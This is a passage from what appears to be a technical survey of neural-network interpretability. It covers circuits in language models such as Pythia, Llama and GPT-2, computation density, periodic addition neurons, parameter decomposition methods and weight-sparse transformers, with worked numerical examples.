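In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They tested sufficiency by copying activations from the paired sentence and checking whether the model switched to the other verb. In the fully trained model, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal. The same circuit worked on other kinds of sentences and on examples from Wikipedia.

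Pythia-1B had learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of its training, but the circuit kept changing. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The count fell from 42 at training step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. Two attention heads passed on whether the subject was singular or plural early in training, and a different head did so later. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, circuits also tended to shrink after the behaviour had stabilised. Circuits of quite different sizes can therefore produce the same performance, even in one model.

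Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders by building attribution graphs and measuring how much of the influence on the output they could trace without relying on error terms. At a practical number of active units, some published transcoders did better than neurons, though top-k transcoders did not. But in all but one of the transcoders they tested, at least 40% of the graph nodes in the last third of the layers were near-copies of single neurons.

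### From Dallas to Austin

Besides agreement, which is a choice between two words, Arora and colleagues traced how a model answers questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, had found transcoder units for Texas, the intermediate step, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for equivalent neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions.

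This time they had no paired question, so they scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that were active on every task. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in a different model.

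The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as it should if those neurons represent the intermediate step. Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

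These interventions are better evidence than the labels given to the neuron groups, which don't fit every neuron. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of those in the traced circuit, and the researchers chose them partly because they fit the proposed explanation. The experiment shows that a few neurons control the intermediate step, but it leaves most of the circuit unexplained.

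### Why a whole prediction takes more of the model

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied how much of a model is needed to reproduce its full prediction on ordinary text, testing 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights on 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 20 words each.

They described each model as a graph of edges that carry lists of numbers. At each token and layer, the whole MLP block is one edge, and each attention head has a separate edge for every token it reads from. An edge's score is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers it carries. Starting from the output and working backward, the method keeps edges that score above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The error is the total variation distance between the original prediction P and the reduced graph's prediction Q:

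δ = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

where v runs over all possible next tokens. The error is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

In all 13 models, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the graph grew. If a small circuit did most of the computation, the error would have dropped steeply after the first few edges. In OLMo 2 7B, about 30% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, but not the rest of the prediction. Kervadec and colleagues call the area under the error curve the computation density. A straight line from 1 to 0 has a density of 0.5, and most passages had densities near the middle of the scale.

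The density also depended on the text. Some passages needed few edges and others nearly all of them, and passages that needed many edges in one model tended to need many in others (the average correlation was 0.48). Predicting rare words required more of the graph than predicting common ones.

Both results can be right, because the two studies measure different things. Here is an invented example in which a circuit is perfect by one measure and poor by the other:

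| Next word | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| are | 50% | 20% |
| is | 5% | 2% |
| were | 30% | 2% |
| all others | 15% | 76% |

The difference between two logits depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. "Are" is ten times as likely as "is" in both columns, so the circuit has a faithfulness of 1 on agreement. Yet the total variation distance is at least 0.61, because the circuit has lost most of the model's information about the next word.

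The two studies also use different units. With 32 attention heads and 20 tokens, the last token has up to 640 attention edges in each layer but only one MLP edge. Kervadec and colleagues' density therefore depends almost entirely on attention edges, and Arora and colleagues left attention intact. If a prediction depends on a single neuron in an MLP block, Kervadec and colleagues' graph has to include the whole block. Arora and colleagues' circuits still needed a great many edges.

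The scores may account for some of the gap too. A large list of numbers doesn't necessarily affect the output, since later layers may not use it or may cancel it out. Choosing edges by Kervadec and colleagues' score worked better than choosing them at random at every size, but they acknowledge that a better method might find smaller graphs. They also replaced removed edges with zeros rather than averages, which may exaggerate the error. Neither group ran the other's test, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes.

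The sparse result is useful to someone who wants rules or equations only if the question is narrow, such as choosing between singular and plural. Kervadec and colleagues' results suggest that there is probably no short account of everything the model predicts after an ordinary sentence, at least in terms of heads and blocks.

### Addition, from neurons to a formula

Addition is one of the few cases where researchers can say quite precisely what a group of neurons in a large model computes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and identified the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B mentioned in the previous section.

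They had reason to expect Llama to add months using a circle. In 2023, Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. reported that small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, use periodic functions. The twelve months can be represented as angles spaced 30 degrees apart. Adding months then means adding angles, and December leads back to January. Llama does represent the months in a circle, so it could have used the same method.

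The model uses ordinary addition instead. Feucht and colleagues found the part of the residual stream that carries the answer and copied its contents from the August question into an addition prompt. The model then tended to output 14, because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14, though it sometimes output 114. Questions with the same answer led to different numbers when their sums differed, as with 3 and 15 for March. A calculation that had already wrapped around at 12 could not have distinguished them. The model converts 14 into February only in later layers.

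The addition takes place mainly in the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's output direction lies in the part of the residual stream that carries the answer:

ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

where d is the neuron's output direction and R projects it onto that part. Only 28 of the block's roughly 14,000 neurons had a value above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The table shows the model's accuracy on sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

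| Neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All working | 94.6% |
| Only the 28 working | 86.4% |
| All except the 28 working | 24.1% |
| The 28 with their signs reversed | 3.0% |

Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum. A neuron with period 10, for example, behaves the same way for 4, 14 and 24. The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream. Within a plane, the group's outputs add up to an arrow whose angle encodes the remainder when the sum is divided by the period:

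angle = 360° × (a + b) / T

Take the question of what time it is four hours after 18:00. The sum is 22, so the arrows should point as follows:

| Period T | Remainder of 22 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

The measured arrows are close to these angles. The numbers 2, 22 and 42 have the same angle at a period of 20, and the neurons with periods of 50 and 100 barely activate on this prompt, so the rough size of the sum presumably comes from other parts of the model.

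The short periods help the model distinguish neighbouring sums. These sums are only 3.6 degrees apart with a period of 100, but 180 degrees apart with a period of 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

The neurons can combine a and b because each one multiplies two weighted sums. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. A standard identity shows why multiplication is useful here:

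cos(θa + θb) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

Each product on the right has one factor that depends on a and another that depends on b, as these neurons do. A single product doesn't depend only on a + b, but several can add up to something that does, which would explain why the neurons work in groups. The equation is an idealised description of the neurons, because their gates are not exact sines and cosines. In plain addition problems, both factors respond to both numbers.

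Other studies support parts of this account. Arora and colleagues searched the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B for neurons whose contribution depends on the remainder when a sum is divided by a particular number. They found strong examples for 10, 2 and 5, but none for 3, 7 or 9. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant? (2026)* reports that smaller and larger Llama 3 models share an arithmetic circuit across symbols, code and word problems, and that it is necessary and sufficient.

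The contribution of layer 18 is thus close to a formula. For each period T, it adds roughly

r_T · [cos(2π(a + b)/T) · c_T + sin(2π(a + b)/T) · s_T]

to the residual stream, where c_T and s_T are the two directions that span the plane for that period and r_T is the length of the arrow. Unlike the multiplication formula that Tan and colleagues fitted to a model's answers, its periods have an obvious connection to decimal numbers, and researchers can point to the neurons behind each term.

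But the formula covers only one step. Earlier layers have to turn the written numbers into periodic signals and bring them to the last token, and later layers have to turn the arrows into a digit or the name of a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the model gets from 14 to February. Keeping only the 28 neurons in layer 18 also lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, mostly when both numbers are large, so the set probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

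The formula's variables also do not fully control the answer. When Feucht and colleagues changed the angles to those of a different sum, the model's answer followed on average, but only after they had made the arrows ten times as long. On some prompts, such as "three months after January", the intervention largely failed. They tested only one model, on questions that add forward in time. For addition, unlike most language tasks, the researchers knew the correct function before they looked for it.

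## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A list of active features shows what a model represents on a given input, but not how its weights compute one feature from another. Transcoders don't show this either, because they replace an MLP block with a different function whose units don't correspond to particular weights. Neurons work as units for some circuits, but a single computation can also be spread across parts of several neurons, attention heads or layers. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights themselves and searches for parts that the model uses together.

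### A matrix as a sum of pieces

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one piece, u vᵀ. Given an input x, the piece computes a single number, v · x, and outputs u multiplied by that number. So v is the piece's read direction and u is its write direction. Every matrix is a sum of such pieces, and its rank is the smallest number of pieces needed.

For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has rank two, and

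W = 2 (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

| Input | Output of W | Output of 2 (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ | Output of (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

If these are the only inputs that occur, each needs just one piece, even though all four weights are nonzero. Splitting W into its two rows, one per neuron, also gives two rank-one pieces that add up to W. But each input needs both rows, so splitting by neuron works less well for this matrix.

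A matrix can have more useful pieces than its rank. Take the matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the three directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ that stored three features in two neurons. The matrix equals

w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ

Suppose the input is w₁ and we apply the ReLU readout from the earlier example to the matrix's output. The whole matrix gives (1.5, 0, 0), and the piece w₁w₁ᵀ alone gives (1, 0, 0). If we add the other two pieces at any level between zero and full strength, the first number stays between 1 and 1.5 and the others stay at 0. When later layers depend only on which feature is present, one piece is enough for each feature, so a rank-two matrix has three meaningful parts.

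### Four requirements and their losses

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for the pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each should be simple. Few should be necessary on any one input, and the model should still work on that input when any combination of the others is removed.

For the sum, the loss includes the average squared difference between the original weights and the total of the pieces:

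(1/N) Σ (W − Σ u vᵀ)²

where N is the number of weights. Any difference that remains becomes an extra piece, which the model must always be able to do without.

A second neural network learns to estimate each piece's causal importance g at every token, where 1 means that the model needs the piece there and 0 means that it doesn't. To keep the number of necessary pieces small, the loss adds up gᵖ over all pieces and tokens. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the necessary pieces.

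The importance values also determine how far training may weaken a piece. It multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can have any strength. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original predictions and the masked model's, which is 0 when they are identical. One loss term draws r at random, and another searches for the values of r that do the most damage.

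Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both count as important. If the test only removed all the unimportant pieces at once, a decomposition could pass by having a separate piece for every training text, each producing the right output when all the others were off. This lookup table would match the model's outputs perfectly without explaining how the model computes them.

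Rank-one pieces are fairly simple, but one piece can still serve two unrelated purposes. A last penalty therefore falls more heavily on pieces that are often important. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one piece over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). This expression is about 9,970 for a piece that is fully important on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 in total for two pieces that divide those tokens equally. The plain sum of gᵖ is 1,000 in both cases, so penalizing that sum would not favor splitting the piece.

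### From attributions to adversarial masks

Braun and colleagues introduced the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each component was a full set of weights for the network. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the k highest-scoring ones, and trained their sum to reproduce the original network's output.

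In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe three problems with the earlier method. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of what matters. Their stochastic method instead splits each matrix into rank-one pieces. A piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes only 3,840 numbers to store. Learned importance values and random masks replace k and the gradient-based estimates. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that the earlier method could hardly handle. However, it breaks a mechanism that spans several matrices into fragments, which someone then has to group.

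Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the stochastic method to transformers. A word's importance can depend on its context, so they let the importance estimate draw on other tokens. They then decomposed GPT-2 small into 96 pieces using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Removing a direction that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely. The probability of "basketball" fell most when they removed both a direction for "obe" and another for "Bryant". However, two sentences constrain a decomposition very little. Christensen and Smith note that training can write new computation into unused pieces, and they added losses to discourage this.

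Random masks also miss rare but harmful combinations. Suppose 500 unimportant pieces each add 1 to an output and 500 others each subtract 1. With random masks, the total is typically off by about 9, but keeping only the positive pieces shifts it by 500. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without a search for bad masks could do worse than random guessing under the worst masks. Their adversarial method adds that search, along with the penalty on frequently used pieces.

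The same example shows why complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, many unused features each contribute a little interference, which normally cancels out. A search that could tailor its masks to a single text would choose masks that stop this cancellation. In their tests, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same values of r to a whole batch of texts, so that the search has to find systematic faults.

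### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token.

The table shows the model's loss on new text with different pieces turned on. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model took to reach the same loss.

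| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is enough to return the model's performance to an early stage of its training. The 205 pieces therefore give a simplified account of each prediction, and the omitted pieces still matter.

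The decomposition had lower loss at the same sparsity than transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each MLP block separately. This held for three ways of counting active parts. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the model's final predictions, as they had trained the pieces. But those transcoders were fragile. Some had been trained on the original model's activations, and they raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested that way, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each transcoder received inputs containing the errors of earlier ones. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the tests.

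The pieces also showed little of the feature splitting that occurs in SAEs and transcoders, which the requirement about combinations should prevent. If one piece handled poodles and another dachshunds, each producing the full output of a general dog piece, switching both on would make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time, whereas the number of active transcoder units grew with dictionary size.

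The pieces vary between training runs, even though their number is stable. On average, a piece's read direction had a similarity of 0.52 to its best match in a run with a different random seed, and its write direction had a similarity of 0.48. Ordinary transcoders for single layers scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a piece belongs to one valid way of dividing the computation and may not be the model's own unit.

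### Attention spread over several heads

The method can also divide attention, which the attribution graphs in the previous section froze. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier ones. If x and y are the activations at the two positions, and we ignore the adjustment for their distance, the score is

Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a query piece and a key piece. The read directions v are the same for every head, while each head has its own section of u. One pair can therefore affect several heads.

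In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece are important on more than 96% of tokens. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several of the six heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on it. Studying only the head with the strongest effect would therefore have missed part of the mechanism.

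Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually important only when "it", "there" or a similar word comes before the verb, because two key pieces respond to those words. The query piece is also highly active in "he is", but it has no matching key there, so a list of active units would not make clear why it matters in one case and not the other. Together, the query and key pieces form a crude detector that sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

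### A pronoun, a bracket and an edit

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used two methods to search for the pieces needed for this prediction. In one, they switched everything else off. Six pieces were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

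When the circuit also had to withstand harmful combinations of the other pieces, the search kept 150 pieces. Under such combinations, the six-piece circuit's probability for "her" fell below 0.0005, while the larger circuit's was 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they leave out much of what suppresses competing answers. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in many published circuits, since most researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it in one fixed way.

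An ordinary ablation in the bracket example supports the concern behind the worst-case standard. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention output pieces in the second layer from the full model cuts this to 0.015. But removing the same pieces from the bracket circuit, with everything else off, leaves the probability close to 1, so one would wrongly conclude from that test that the model doesn't need them.

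The bracket circuit has 158 pieces, many of which handle opening or closing symbols. Attention carries information about the "<" forward, and MLP pieces in the last two layers then promote ">". Removing the two most influential MLP pieces lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046, but other closing symbols become more likely. So these two pieces help select the type of bracket, while other parts of the model still signal that something is open.

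The researchers also edited the model by hand, using a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. With only 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case, so the edit is a proof of concept for situations where examples are scarce.

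### Cost and limits

Based on its stated dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps explain. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's own training, and each step included several updates to the harmful masks. Several settings also need retuning for each new model.

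The decomposition isn't robust to a longer search for harmful masks. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition must be for explanations of single predictions to combine into an account of the whole model.

The paper's graphs also show how strongly pieces influence one another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them. Two pieces can act on the same neuron, where the nonlinear function makes their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. A full explanation of the model would have to describe these interactions, and the paper includes only a preliminary study of them.

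### Rewriting the weights as sparse factors

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a method that takes less compute and makes the connections sparse. It approximates a trained matrix W by the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece, or unit, that reads from few coordinates and writes to few. In Bushnaq and colleagues' method, few pieces are important at a time, but each can connect to every coordinate.

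For activations h, written as rows, the method minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so the algorithm adjusts one factor while holding the other fixed, keeps its largest entries, and then switches. No second network is necessary.

Yan and colleagues first replaced the output matrix of one MLP block in GPT-2 small. The table compares the replacements. The connections per unit follow from the matrix sizes and are averages for the sparse factors.

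| Replacement | Tokens used for fitting | Rise in loss | Connections per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, half as many nonzeros as W | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 1,536 |
| Sparse factors, a quarter as many | 16,384 | 0.0083 | 768 |
| Transcoder with 3,072 units | 2.05 million | 0.0005 | 3,840 |
| Modified adversarial decomposition | 4.19 million | 0.0009 | 3,840 |

They ranked the units by estimated effect on four tasks and kept the highest-ranked ones. At similar loss, circuits made from sparse factors needed fewer connections on all four tasks, and usually fewer units. One task was to complete a span of years with a later year. The sparser factors needed 12,303 connections to keep the full score on this task when ablated units were set to zero, and the transcoder needed 184,320. This comparison isn't at equal loss, as the table shows. The transcoder's total corresponds to 48 units, so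 much of the difference comes from how many connections each unit has.

The results provide little evidence about the adversarial method itself, because its original version didn't reproduce the single matrix accurately enough and Yan and colleagues used a variant instead. The variant fits the matrix's outputs and drops the requirement about arbitrary combinations. Since the rest of GPT-2 kept working normally, these circuits describe only one matrix's part in a task, not the whole mechanism. When the researchers replaced both matrices of the MLP block, the results were mixed, and transcoders were competitive on several measures.

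Splitting the matrix seems to work better when the pieces are sparse. Yan and colleagues also tried exact factorisations with dense pieces, including the standard singular value decomposition, which gives the two pieces in the 2 × 2 example. The dense pieces needed more connections than the sparse ones, although on some tasks they needed about as few units.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with factors raised the loss to 3.90, because errors built up from layer to layer. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with sparse weights, the approach of the next section, reached 3.45 with almost the same number of nonzero weights. Producing the factors took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model, but the first figure leaves out the tokens used to train GPT-2 itself. The two models' circuits were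 about equally small on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits made from factors hurt performance, but removing the sparse model's circuits had little effect.

The method also worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, using as few as 2,048 tokens. Nobody has yet shown that it can replace all the matrices of a model that size. The units it finds also depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of nonzeros allowed, so a small circuit found this way is one of several possible descriptions of the computation.

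## Training a network to be sparse or to yield formulas

Pruning and weight decomposition start from a trained network whose features are already spread across neurons. Researchers can also constrain the network during training, so that it has to organise its computation within those limits. One approach allows each neuron only a few connections. Another, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, replaces weights with curves that a person may be able to recognise. Both can make small networks much easier to read, but neither has yet produced a readable network that competes with large ordinary ones.

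### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each training step makes an ordinary small update to all the weights, then keeps those with the largest absolute values in each table and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with every weight kept, and the number kept falls steadily over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

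Pruning after training deletes connections from a network that has already learned its computation, and in Zhang's experiments this did not make circuits smaller. Here, the set of connections in use can change throughout training. Weights at zero still receive updates, and a zero weight returns to use if an update makes it larger than one of the weights in use.

A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. If a concept were spread over ten coordinates, every neuron that used it would need ten connections, so the limit on connections discourages spreading. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the model, and they give the model one dense table that predicts each token from the one before it, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

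To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. The nodes of a circuit can be neurons, single channels inside attention heads, or single coordinates that a block reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i has an adjustable number τᵢ, which controls a gate:

gateᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

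An open gate leaves the node's activation alone, and a closed gate replaces it with its mean over the training text. The search adjusts the τ values to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of keeping a node. Because the gate jumps from 0 to 1, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. At the end, it picks the number of nodes that brings the task loss to 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

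At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit in the sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparser weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse when the model's width stayed the same. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them.

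### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same is true of single quotation marks. The circuit for this task has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its first step takes place in the first MLP block, where two neurons respond to the opening mark. In idealised numbers, their activations are:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
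|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is nearly constant and positive, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the detector is active. It then copies the type to the last token. A positive value promotes a closing double quote, and a negative one promotes a single quote.

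To check that the query can be treated as a constant, the researchers fixed it at one value for all text. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think that, with so few connections, someone could find this circuit without any examples of the task, but some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

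### A bracket counter and its predicted failures

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket, as in the flat list "[1, 2", or two, as in the nested list "[[1, 2". Each opening bracket activates a detector. A head in an early layer attends about equally to every token, so it averages the detector's activation over the text. With d opening brackets among n tokens, the average is roughly d/n. A later head promotes the double bracket only when this average exceeds a threshold.

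This is an odd way to count, because the result depends on how long the text is. The invented numbers below show what should go wrong if the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
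| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of text on the whole, unpruned model, and it made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists. They may therefore use a similar average, although nobody traced their circuits to check.

Successful predictions like these are better evidence for a circuit than its small size. But the researchers examined only three circuits in this much detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the bracket counter, they manually removed parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. They warn that such adjustments can hide superposition. The circuit's channels also have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be hard to find without examples of the task.

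The remaining circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers describe this circuit as only partly disentangled.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The search for circuits can also find a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then gave the search a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when Leo ran home," the model had to produce "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female.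 About 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she," took about 10.

The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have created it. A search that selects which of thousands of nodes to remove can leave a combination that behaves in a new way.

Pruning can also change the roles of individual nodes. One node was active on male names in the original model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that had attended strongly to the name attended equally to every token after pruning. It still worked because its remaining value channels were almost inactive on everything except names.

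A further test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right next word was "him". The search prompts always contained one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore match the pronoun to the first name's gender or choose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's, but only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender prompts. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

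Drori replaced removed activations with zeros rather than their means because zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that means would have been more faithful. The results count against this way of finding circuits more than against sparse training itself. But they weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, because the model may not actually use some of the circuits counted.

### Explaining single weights

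If each weight in a sparse model has a clear function, it should be possible to describe some of the weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated such descriptions in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each intended to pick out the tokens where the weight matters. The program for one weight checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

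To test a program, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the program returns "true". If the description is right, this should restore the model's performance. They measure

recovery = 1 − (L_restored − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

where L_full is the model's normal loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_restored is the loss with the weight restored only at the chosen tokens. They calculate the same quantity for all the other tokens and call it the inverse, which should be close to zero. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. To pass, a program needs a score of at least 0.75 and must return "true" on no more than half the tokens.

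For example, removing a weight might raise the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it at the chosen tokens gives 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, and the program passes.

A program can also fit chance patterns in the text it came from, so the researchers tested each one on new text. The strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten new samples and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high. The table covers only nonzero weights.

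| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between Drori's two models is the most informative because the models share an architecture and training text. Weights with larger effects were also easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the robust test.

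Most of the programs check for one token or its immediate neighbours. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine incoming weights. According to their descriptions, some of these weights cover one-digit numbers and others cover two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust description. Some of them may depend on meaning or on distant context, which these short programs can't express, so a better method could probably explain more of them. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the programs, though the order of the four models stays the same. A description of when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but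 they count the parameters that are zero, which need no explanation.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

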